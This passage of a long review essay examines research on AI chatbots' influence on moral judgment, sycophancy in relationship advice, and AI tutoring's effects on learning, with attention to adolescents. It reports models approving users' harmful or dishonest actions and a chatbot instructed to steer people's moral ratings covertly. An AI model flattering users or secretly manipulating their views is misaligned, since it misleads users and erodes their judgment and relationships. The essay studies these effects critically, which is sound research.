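| Rule-based chatbot: outcome score | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based chatbot: rule score | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based chatbot: outcome score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

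Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own theory and left the other roughly unchanged. Two weeks later, more than two thirds of each increase remained. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments rather than just going along with them.

A simpler explanation is that participants may have accepted the chatbot's verdicts one by one without learning its theory. They judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, and each chatbot applied a single theory to all of them, so accepting its verdicts would have raised their scores on that theory. Two weeks later, they might still have remembered some of their answers. All the participants also had real conversations with a chatbot that gave reasons, so the study cannot show whether verdicts without reasons would have worked as well.

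The second study offers some evidence of a broader effect. Its participants were 274 American adults with an average age of 40, and one group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots were not set up to discuss. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores, and people with higher rule scores were less willing to support almost every policy, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. The outcome-based chatbot had no comparable effect, perhaps because people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy will do.

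Lyu and colleagues think that a stronger commitment to rules makes people wary of endorsing anything that might violate a moral value, so they prefer to leave things as they are. But participants may also have kept saying no out of habit, because the rule-based chatbot had just encouraged them to reject the proposed action in 20 dilemmas. The policy questions came immediately afterwards, so it's unclear how long this reluctance lasted.

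### A chatbot that pushed towards the middle

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied people closer in age to adolescents. Their 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, had an average age of 22.8. Each participant rated how immoral eight scenes were, from 1 to 9. One scene showed a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job. After rating a scene, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scene again. In four of these conversations the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating, and in the other four it discussed neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

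The chatbot tried to lower participants' scene ratings if they were above 5 and raise them if they were below 5. Among the 47 people who completed the follow-up, the ratings it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 right after the chat and were at 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 of them had given ratings below 5, and those rose from an average of 3.19 to 4.44 right after the chat and were at 4.67 two weeks later. Average ratings hardly changed after the neutral chats.

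The chatbot pushed ratings in the direction many of them would have moved anyway. A student may rate a scene 8 partly because of a passing mood or how they happened to picture it, and if asked again, they are more likely to give a lower number than a higher one. Someone who gives a 2 is likely to move up for the same reason. This is called regression to the mean. The neutral chats do not rule it out, because their average combines high and low ratings, so a fall in the high ones could cancel out a rise in the low ones.

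Teng and colleagues address this in their supplement by splitting the neutral scenes into those initially rated above 5 and those initially rated below 5. Neither set's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings the chatbot had targeted did. This is a good answer for the immediate effect.

It works less well for the claim that the effect lasted. Between the end of the chat and the follow-up, high ratings of the neutral scenes also fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But if one set of ratings drops at once and the other drops later, the gap between them shrinks. To show a lasting effect, they would have to compare the total change over two weeks in scenes with the same starting range. They don't report that comparison, and the long-term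 results in their main paper don't split the neutral scenes by starting range. So the evidence doesn't establish that the effect lasted two weeks, let alone that it grew, as they suggest.

Another problem, which splitting the scenes cannot fix, is that participants in the neutral chat spent five minutes thinking about pets instead of the manager and her relative. Thinking harder about almost any scene may bring up complications and make an extreme rating look less reasonable. A chatbot that discussed the scene without favouring a direction would have made a better comparison. The researchers could also have chosen the direction at random, so that the chatbot sometimes had to push a rating of 7 towards 9.

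A chatbot that asks questions can still be steering users towards a particular answer. The one in this study was instructed to be respectful, to raise considerations through questions and comparisons, and never to reveal which way it was steering. To make someone more lenient, it could ask about the wrongdoer's motives or whether the damage was reversible. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the chatbot that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, but similar ratings are only indirect evidence of that.

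### Ordinary assistants

Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to change people's ratings, and Lyu and colleagues made theirs defend one theory throughout. Even the laptop advice came from a model instructed to argue for one side. The bridge studies used the most ordinary advice, which ChatGPT gave in reply to plain questions. But the researchers selected replies with a clear recommendation, and they report that later versions of ChatGPT identified the trolley problem and did not take a side. In everyday use, an assistant may present several views or simply agree with the user. These experiments show that AI advice can change a moral judgment, but they don't show how often an ordinary assistant does so.

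An assistant can have a moral leaning without anyone intending it to persuade. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian (more focused on the best overall outcome) from one version to the next. Such a change would reach millions of users at once, whereas a friend with unusual views influences far fewer people, and other friends can disagree.

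How a question is posed can also affect the answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Small edits to the text made little difference, but telling the story from another person's point of view changed whom the models blamed, as did changing the order in which a model gave its verdict and its explanation. The changes were concentrated in borderline cases, which are presumably the ones people most want help with. Two friends who each describe the same quarrel to an assistant might therefore receive different verdicts, and neither would notice a problem if they checked only that their own reply seemed reasonable.

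### From a changed answer to a changed ability

All these experiments measured what people concluded. None asked them to explain their judgment of a new case without help, as the Swiss children did in their essays. The policy questions were new, but participants only had to say how much they agreed. The results don't show whether advice affected anyone's ability to judge, because a person can take advice about a laptop and still judge the next problem as well as before.

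The participants were also all adults. Some were as young as 18, but the average age in most of the studies was over 30. Applying the results to adolescents is therefore an inference, and it's not obvious whether AI advice would influence them more or less than adults. Younger adolescents often object when someone tells them what to do about matters they see as their own. But the Japanese adults were more likely to change sides when they found a dilemma difficult, and 14-year-olds in the American interviews were almost evenly split over the dropped $10. Adolescents who can see both sides of a problem but cannot yet weigh them may be especially willing to accept a verdict. If so, AI advice would influence them most while they are still learning to weigh the sides themselves.

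Repeating the third laptop study with 13- and 17-year-olds would be a good start. If good reasons persuaded the 17-year-olds more than a bare recommendation did, but made no difference to the 13-year-olds, that would suggest adolescents get better at using the reasons in advice. The researchers could then give both groups an unfamiliar dilemma with no adviser and ask them to explain what they would do.

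## What happens to a quarrel when the assistant takes the user's side?

Suppose the girl in the exam case gives her friend until Friday to own up, but loses her nerve and tells a teacher on Wednesday. The friend finds out and calls her a traitor. That evening the girl describes the quarrel to an AI assistant and asks whether she did anything wrong. She mentions the cheating and the pupil the school was blaming, but leaves out her promise to wait until Friday.

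A classmate who knew them both might ask about Friday, and the friend certainly would. The assistant has only the girl's account, so even an impartial one could clear her of blame too easily. A sycophantic assistant might also pass over faults she did mention, such as not warning her friend. She could then end the day without hearing any objections, which are what make people revise their reasons when they argue with peers.

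### How often models approve

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They began with 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered. The human answers endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time. The researchers reported that the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points, which would make it about 87%.

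The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer of every post, but the models on average cleared the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one writer who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". The models also endorsed 47% of a collection of harmful or dishonest actions, such as lying about when one had sent some documents.

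The first and last percentages count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, about 885 of the 3,027 advice requests received such a reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint that models still endorsed more than people did when the other replies were counted. They also explain that the models had to label the writer of each Reddit post as either at fault or not at fault. Random guessing would have cleared about half the writers. The 51% therefore shows that models often missed faults that the forum saw, but it does not show that they favoured the user. To show that, the researchers would also have needed posts whose writers the forum had cleared.

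### An approving reply or a disapproving one

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In two of them, participants imagined being a Reddit poster whom the forum had blamed but GPT-4o had cleared. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the poster's conduct or called it wrong. In the live experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

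Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with replies in a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
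| Imagined quarrel, with replies labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. After a disapproving reply from the assistant, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. Writing a message is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating, although it is easier to apologise to an imaginary person than to a real one.

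Participants rated approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more inclined to return to it. Neither a warm tone nor whether a reply was labelled as human or AI made a significant difference to their judgments of the quarrel, although they trusted replies labelled as human more. This matches the earlier experiments on moral advice, in which people followed advisers they trusted less.

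One possible explanation for these effects is that approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. An approving assistant might never bring up the friend's side.

The live experiment has two weaknesses. First, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat every user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They used no neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval, so the difference between the groups may have arisen because approval made people surer of themselves or because disapproval made them less sure. Second, nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, and the disapproving chatbot condemned everyone, including anyone who had done nothing wrong. The results show that a chatbot's stance sways people, but not that the approving chatbot made their judgments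 less accurate.

People may also fail to notice that a chatbot is taking their side. Participants in these experiments often called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair". Stanford University (2026) gives the example of someone who had pretended to be unemployed for two years to their girlfriend. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Yet in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than mild ones, by 2.3 standard deviations. People can evidently recognise flattery when a questionnaire asks about it, but in the middle of a quarrel, without that prompt, they may simply think the assistant has understood.

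### A neutral chatbot, and three weeks of use

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison with a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Cheng and Lee also worked on this research, so it is not an independent check. In one experiment, 1,099 people talked once to either a sycophantic chatbot or the neutral one about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in the conflict more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

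This makes the earlier results less alarming. Much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may have arisen because disapproving replies made people more willing to apologise. But the two teams measured different things, and a girl can understand why her friend is angry and still refuse to apologise.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about matters such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The rest used no chatbot. The sycophantic group preferred asking friends and family for advice over asking the chatbot, but by a smaller margin than the neutral group did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people. The group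 without a chatbot did not complete the weekly surveys, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

In another of their experiments, 592 adults had one conversation about a personal problem, then thought about discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). Both effects are small. But if the girl feels that she has talked enough, she has less reason to call the classmate who would have asked about Friday.

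When 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, and they tended to say it understood them best. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### The same quarrel, told differently

Ordinary assistants do not always say who was wrong. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) gave four models 690 invented everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" No model refused to answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict in about 65% of its replies, while GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models more often discussed the situation without giving one.

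When models do give a verdict, it can depend on how the user tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measured this effect by having GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judge 2,939 Reddit quarrels from early 2025. When asked the same question three times, the models gave inconsistent verdicts in 4 to 13% of cases. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the stories in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases, changed 24.3% of verdicts, although the conflict stayed the same.

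Single sentences also affected the verdict, and not always as sycophancy would predict. A model often blamed the writer more when she added "I don't think I did anything wrong here" or admitted to having reacted this way before. A human judge might also count a repeated fault against someone, but a girl who admits to a bad habit may then get a harsher verdict than one who hides it.

The way the researchers asked for a verdict affected the answer most. They moved the instructions, asked for the explanation before the verdict, or gave the story with no instructions. A model reached the same verdict under all three conditions only 35.7% of the time. Some of this inconsistency is measurement error. Without instructions, the models wrote free-form advice, and two people sorting these replies into the five possible verdicts agreed on only 66% of them. Still, a verdict that depends this much on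 the format of the question is weak evidence about who was at fault.

None of these changes gave the model the other person's version of the conflict. An earlier test by Cheng and others did, and *The Fragility* cites its finding that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the conflicts.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, on 78 moral dilemmas. Each model gave a judgment on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a different judgment. The models moved 30 to 50% of the way towards the new position when it was one or two points from their own, but only 7 to 24% when it was four or more points away. The newer models accommodated a wider range of views than the older ones before they began to resist.

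Some of this movement may be reasonable, since a good argument should change a judgment. But the movement suggests a newer model may reject an outrageous excuse and still move towards an account only slightly kinder to the user than the facts allow. Most people who quarrel with a friend probably give that kind of account.

Companies have also tried to make their models less sycophantic. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. Willison (2026) quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Kerns reports in *Selling Sycophancy* that Anthropic's explanations include users giving one-sided accounts and pushing back, and that users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% overall. After training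 on guidance conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance.

This is encouraging, but Anthropic was grading its own models, using an automatic classifier that had only the user's side of the story. The classifier could detect empty praise or a model that gave way under pressure, but not that the girl had broken a promise she never mentioned. Anthropic's percentages are not comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, because Anthropic counted failures to speak frankly, while Cheng and colleagues counted approval of an action.

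### What researchers argue about adolescents

The experiments on sycophancy described here tested adults. *An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice* reports an experiment that compared parents' advice with advice from language models. In it, 404 adolescents aged 13 to 17 read about dating conflicts. The experiment tested the quality of the advice, not whether agreeing with adolescents makes them less willing to apologise.

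Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) summarises two risks that the psychologist Thao Ha and four co-authors raise in a 2026 article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. Adolescents may use AI instead of having difficult conversations with the people involved, and so get less practice at handling conflict. They may also come to expect friends and partners to respond as quickly and approvingly as a chatbot does.

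Disabled World's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026) identifies the article as a commentary, although the headline uses the word "study". The article draws on other groups' surveys, including one in which 42% had used chatbots for friendship-related purposes, and on remarks by teenagers who met the researchers. Some described turning to a chatbot for validation after arguing with a partner. These remarks show that the worry is realistic, but they don't establish how common the problem is or whether it harms anyone's development. Ha is also recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study, which could provide better evidence. An opinion article in *JAMA Pediatrics*, *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), also lists reinforcing bad behaviour as a possible effect of AI that often agrees with users, but does not test whether this happens.

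The three-week study of adults offers limited support for these arguments. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, which counts against the first risk, but their lower satisfaction is compatible with the second. Adolescents could differ in either respect. They have had fewer friendships to compare with a chatbot, but they see their friends at school nearly every day, whether or not they want to discuss a quarrel.

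Early adolescents tend to confuse free choice with moral right, so they may be especially open to replies like "You did what's right for you," which Cheng and colleagues give as an example of sycophancy. A thirteen-year-old who has excluded a classmate from a party could take that reply as confirmation that the matter concerns only her own choices, whereas a friend might have asked how the classmate felt. None of the studies described here tested this inference.

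### Calming down and making up

An assistant can also help end a quarrel. The girl can type her anger into a chatbot instead of sending it to her friend. In the three-week study, people felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than to the others, so some affirmation may help a furious person calm down. An adolescent might otherwise tell no one. In interviews for *The adaptive ecological trap*, a ninth-grade girl said that her parents might lecture her if she told them about her worries.

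*Conversational AI and Personal Growth*, a review of research on chatbots, reports that people found AI replies about relationships more empathic and helpful than those of human experts. This is a reason to expect people to use AI replies, but it is weak evidence that the replies help settle conflicts. People also rate replies more highly when the replies approve of them, and that approval can make them less willing to settle a conflict.

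The best evidence that an assistant could encourage repair comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The disapproving replies in those experiments included the other person's perspective more often, and most people who read them apologised in their messages. But those replies also told people they were wrong, and it is unclear which of the two led to the apologies. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without a verdict, and its users were no better at taking the other person's perspective than users of the sycophantic one. Describing the other person's side may not be enough if the user can read it and then disregard it.

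Repair is not always the right aim. A boy whose friends regularly humiliate him may need to hear that he has done nothing wrong, and an assistant that encouraged everyone to apologise would fail him. But it is hard for the assistant to distinguish him from a boy who describes himself as the victim only because he lost an argument.

In *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* (2026), elementary school pupils worked through a scripted mediation with a robot to learn how to settle disputes. One suggested solution was for the two sides to move on and stop being friends, so following the steps of mediation does not guarantee reconciliation. The pupils were younger than adolescents, and working through a script is easier than facing a friend after hurting them.

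A chatbot could offer more realistic practice by playing the friend while the girl rehearses an apology. She could try out an opening, hear an angry answer and notice that she has started to make excuses. But the chatbot would base the friend on her description. If she leaves out that she broke her promise, she will practise apologising for the wrong thing and won't be ready when her real friend brings up Friday.

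## Does leaving the thinking to AI keep people from learning to do it?

If the girl in the exam case has a chatbot write her apology, her friend may get a better one than the girl could have written, but the next apology she writes alone could be better or worse as a result. Researchers have compared performance with AI to later performance without it mostly in school and university subjects, especially mathematics, where they can let students practise with AI and then take it away.

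### Doing better with help and learning less

Cognitive offloading is often sensible. Someone who writes a shopping list doesn't have to remember what to buy, and loses nothing by forgetting it the next day. Offloading causes trouble when doing the work is also how the person would have learned something. A pupil who does her multiplication homework with a calculator will get more answers right, but she may not learn to multiply.

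To find out whether an aid keeps people from learning, researchers need to test people while they have it, then test them without it and compare them with people who never had it. An aid can improve people's performance while they use it but leave them doing worse without it than they would have done otherwise.

It also matters whether the person already has the skill. A pilot who relies on autopilot for years may become worse at flying by hand. This is deskilling, and a test before and after would reveal it. A trainee who has always used autopilot has no such skill to lose. Her flying might even improve each year, but less than it would have with more practice.

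Adolescents are mostly in the trainee's position. Moral reasoning usually matures during the teenage years, so a girl who relied on an assistant from 13 to 17 could reason better at 17 than at 13 but still worse than she would have without it. To detect that loss, researchers would have to compare her with similar adolescents who had not relied on an assistant, not just test her at both ages.

### A chatbot in the mathematics classroom

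*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports this kind of comparison, made at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, aged roughly 14 to 17, took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

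The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their notes and textbooks. Others also had a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a version instructed to give hints but never the full solution. It asked students to show their work before it helped, and then revealed as little as possible at a time. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

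These are the approximate average scores out of 100, calculated from the scores of students without AI and the estimated effect of each chatbot:

| | Practice, with any AI help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot limited to hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the drop in exam scores at 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Students with the hint version scored more than twice as high in practice as those without AI, but no better on the exam. The hints therefore prevented most or all of the harm, but there is no sign that they helped students learn more.

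Students who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who used the hint version overestimated how well they had done in the exam. If people overestimate their learning even when they are about to sit an exam, an adolescent who takes moral advice from AI is unlikely to notice that she has missed some practice.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students using the plain chatbot mostly copied its answers. These students failed to catch its arithmetic slips, which should have been easier to spot than faulty reasoning. The chat records also fit this explanation, since students most often just asked the plain chatbot for the answer, while those with the hint version sent more messages and more often attempted the problem themselves. The plain chatbot's errors could also explain the harm, because it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers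 repeatedly asked it for the answers to the 57 practice problems. But on problems where it tended to reason badly, students lost marks in practice without losing significantly more on the matching exam problem.

Copying is a convincing explanation for much of the harm, but the experiment doesn't establish how much harm a more accurate chatbot would do. For problems that the plain chatbot always got right, the researchers' model implies a loss of 3.5 points on the exam, which is not statistically distinguishable from no loss. Current chatbots rarely get school mathematics wrong, so students who copied from one would usually see correct solutions, but they might also have less reason to check them.

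Only the hint chatbot had the teachers' solutions, so the two chatbots also differed in more than whether they gave answers. The exam came at the end of each session, so it measured what students had learned within the last hour or so. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, notes that chatbots were still a novelty at the time and that students may use them differently in subjects without objective criteria, such as writing.

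### Why other AI tutors had different results

Three large trials published in 2026 had conflicting results. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google and Fab AI, reports a clear gain in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, reports a small gain in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a loss at the University of Maryland.

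| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, aged 13 or older | Below-grade-level pupils in grades 6–8 | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| When they used AI | In lessons, in pairs, under a teacher's direction | In remedial sessions, if they chose to | Whenever they chose to |
| What the AI usually did | Asked questions | Asked questions and gave hints | Gave answers |
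| Effect on scores or grades, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 within the same course, −0.29 overall |

Telling an AI to withhold answers is evidently not enough to make students learn much from it. Khanmigo, the tutor in Tennessee, guided pupils with questions on the Khan Academy website, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. When Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, pupils did not use it detectably more. Chalkbeat quotes Oreopoulos as saying that the technology is ready for a keen student but that "most students don't use it that way".

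The gain in Tennessee was about what pupils get from practising on Khan Academy without AI. Many pupils in the comparison group used other practice software, and the new programme differed from that software in several ways, so the trial doesn't show how much Khanmigo itself added.

Students in Sierra Leone used their AI tutor, Google's Gemini, differently. In only 5% of conversations were they mainly trying to get direct answers. Their teachers set the goal of each lesson, prepared opening questions, had the students work in pairs and led a class discussion afterwards. Each student therefore had a partner and a teacher to answer to, which may have made it harder to let Gemini do the work. In Turkey, by contrast, students had a reason to copy, because their practice scores counted towards their grades.

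The comparison classes in Sierra Leone had their usual lessons, so the trial compared the whole arrangement with ordinary teaching. Some of the gain may have come from talking to a partner and to the class, which can help students with or without AI. Google was also evaluating its own product, although an outside company wrote and ran the tests. The average gain could plausibly have been from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

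Students who started stronger in mathematics gained more. On that trend, a student one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. Google and Fab AI suspect that lower motivation, poorer reading and less familiarity with computers held weaker students back. If moral advice works similarly, an assistant that asks good questions may help adolescents who already reason well the most, and those who struggle to explain why they think something is wrong the least.

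The loss at the University of Maryland is the hardest result to explain. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those used it just once. Such occasional use could hardly explain the whole loss, because users' grades would have had to fall by about two standard deviations or more, enough to take an average student almost to the bottom of the class.

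Chance differences between instructors may partly explain the lower grades. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), Liu gave the tutor to 15 of 30 instructors, and a few strict markers among those 15 could have lowered the average grade. Access could also have changed behaviour in ways that the tutor's records miss, for example by making students feel freer to use ChatGPT. Students in classes with access took part much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. Almost every instructor left the tutor in the mode that gives answers directly.

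Students who used the tutor were more likely than their classmates to say they asked their instructor fewer questions, but they may already have been less inclined to ask. If AI moral advice had a similar effect, an adolescent would have fewer conversations with people who could object to her view, and less practice in thinking alone.

### What students can still do later

A few other experiments help show when students learn something from AI that they can use without it. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), more than 6,000 pupils at middle schools in the same Tennessee district practised mathematics with or without AI help and took a test a week later. Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. The most encouraging results came when the software also made pupils master an exercise before moving on, but these gains were only marginally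 significant and mostly on material the pupils had practised.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a larger benefit when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly in supervised pen-and-paper exams. The trial is good evidence that AI help can improve students' unaided work, but it doesn't show that a general assistant students open on their own would have the same effect.

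Even unrestricted access to answers does not always harm learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested 334 university students preparing for an economics exam with a reward for doing well. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after first reading on their own, and some could use it without restriction. AI tutoring improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a summary of the experiment, attributes the improvement to unrestricted access. These students were older than those in Turkey and had a reason to care about how well they could do later.

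There is less evidence on the quality of people's thinking. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stadler and others in which help from a language model reduced students' mental effort but made their scientific inquiry shallower. They also cite an essay-writing study that found differences in brain activity between people who wrote with AI and people who wrote alone. The inquiry study is more relevant to moral judgment, because scientific inquiry and moral judgment both require people to decide which considerations matter. The brain recordings show that the two groups worked differently, but they don't measure learning.

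In these experiments, students tended to learn more when something made them do part of the thinking, such as a teacher, an upcoming exam or software that didn't let them move on until they could solve a problem alone. An adolescent who asks an assistant late at night about a quarrel has none of these. She is more like the Turkish students with the plain chatbot, and she may want the discomfort to end as much as they wanted good marks.

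### Vallor's argument about moral skill

In 2015, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that technology could do to moral skills what automation had done to the skills of machinists. Her argument, which she called one about moral deskilling, has roughly four steps:

1. Good character and practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, depend on moral skills.
2. People develop and keep moral skills by practising them, as craft workers do with theirs.
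3. Technology can take over the situations in which people practise, or crowd them out.
4. If people lose enough of this practice and nothing replaces it, they will lose their moral skills or never develop them.

Vallor wrote before today's chatbots, and her examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots. A robot that looks after an old man, for instance, might spare his daughter work that would have taught her patience. Vallor did not think this outcome was inevitable. She believed technology could also build moral skills, but that neither the market nor the wider culture was encouraging this. The media ethicist Charles Ess, in a forecast for 2035, is more pessimistic and expects AI to undermine people's opportunities "to acquire and practice valued human virtues". For adolescents, acquiring these virtues is a bigger concern than keeping them.

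Treating people well clearly takes skill. Hope meant no harm when she asked her friend about his sunglasses, but she still hurt him. It is less clear how much skill at moral reasoning affects behaviour, because the two are only modestly correlated. An adolescent whose moral reasoning developed more slowly might therefore still treat people about the same way.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that practice helps. The Swiss children who spent a year discussing stories wrote better reasons on their own afterwards, although the later months added little. The kind of practice probably matters as much as the amount. An adolescent who spends an hour alone going over the same grievance may learn less than one who spends ten minutes answering a classmate's objections.

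The evidence is weakest for the claim that AI advice takes practice away. In Turkey, the teachers had assigned the practice problems, so a student who copied an answer would otherwise have had to work on it. But no one requires a teenager to think through a quarrel. Without an assistant, she might have done so or asked her mother, but she might also have watched a video and tried to forget about it. In that case, an assistant that gets her to describe what happened could give her more practice than she would have had.

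Surveys don't settle this, because they don't show what teenagers would have done without a chatbot. To test Vallor's argument, researchers would have to study whether access to a chatbot changes how much adolescents think and talk about moral problems, and then whether that change affects how they reason about new ones. The Turkish experiment shows that using a chatbot can reduce how much students learn in mathematics, but a similar loss in moral judgment is still an inference.

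### How moral questions differ from mathematics

Moral questions have no answer key, unlike the exam in Turkey, which independent graders could mark with a rubric. Teachers there could also give the chatbot the right answers in advance. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports a trial in British secondary schools, raises the question of whether such results extend beyond mathematics, where problems often have solutions that anyone can verify.

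The difference affects how an assistant could help. The hint version led the student towards a known answer. To do the same for the girl in the exam case, an assistant would have to decide in advance what she owes her friend, and its hints would just give her that verdict more slowly. It could still help her without giving a verdict, for example by pointing out that she had left the accused pupil out of her account.

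Some moral answers are better than others, even without an answer key. Hardly anyone thinks it would be right to let an innocent pupil's punishment stand permanently. People disagree more about how long to give the friend to own up, and whether the girl has to warn her before going to a teacher. On such questions, researchers can't just count correct answers after adolescents get help from AI, so they have to judge the reasons the adolescents give.

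This makes the comparison with mathematics less exact, but it doesn't make leaving moral thinking to AI any safer. A student who copies her way through math practice will usually discover in the exam that she hasn't learned the material, while a girl who adopts an assistant's moral verdicts may never take a test that shows her what she can't do.

She does get another kind of feedback, from other people. If she follows an assistant's advice to send a long message listing her friend's faults, she will learn a good deal about the advice from the friend's reply. The Turkish students got no such feedback from the problems they copied. A girl who leaves the decision to the assistant can therefore still learn from the result, particularly if she asks herself why the message went wrong.

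But this feedback is often slow and hard to interpret. A friend may stop replying without saying why, or say that everything is fine when it isn't. The girl also can't learn much from the reply unless she thought about the decision herself. If she considered how her friend would feel and was wrong, she has found a mistake in her own thinking, but if she only pasted in the assistant's words, she may conclude that she needs a better assistant.

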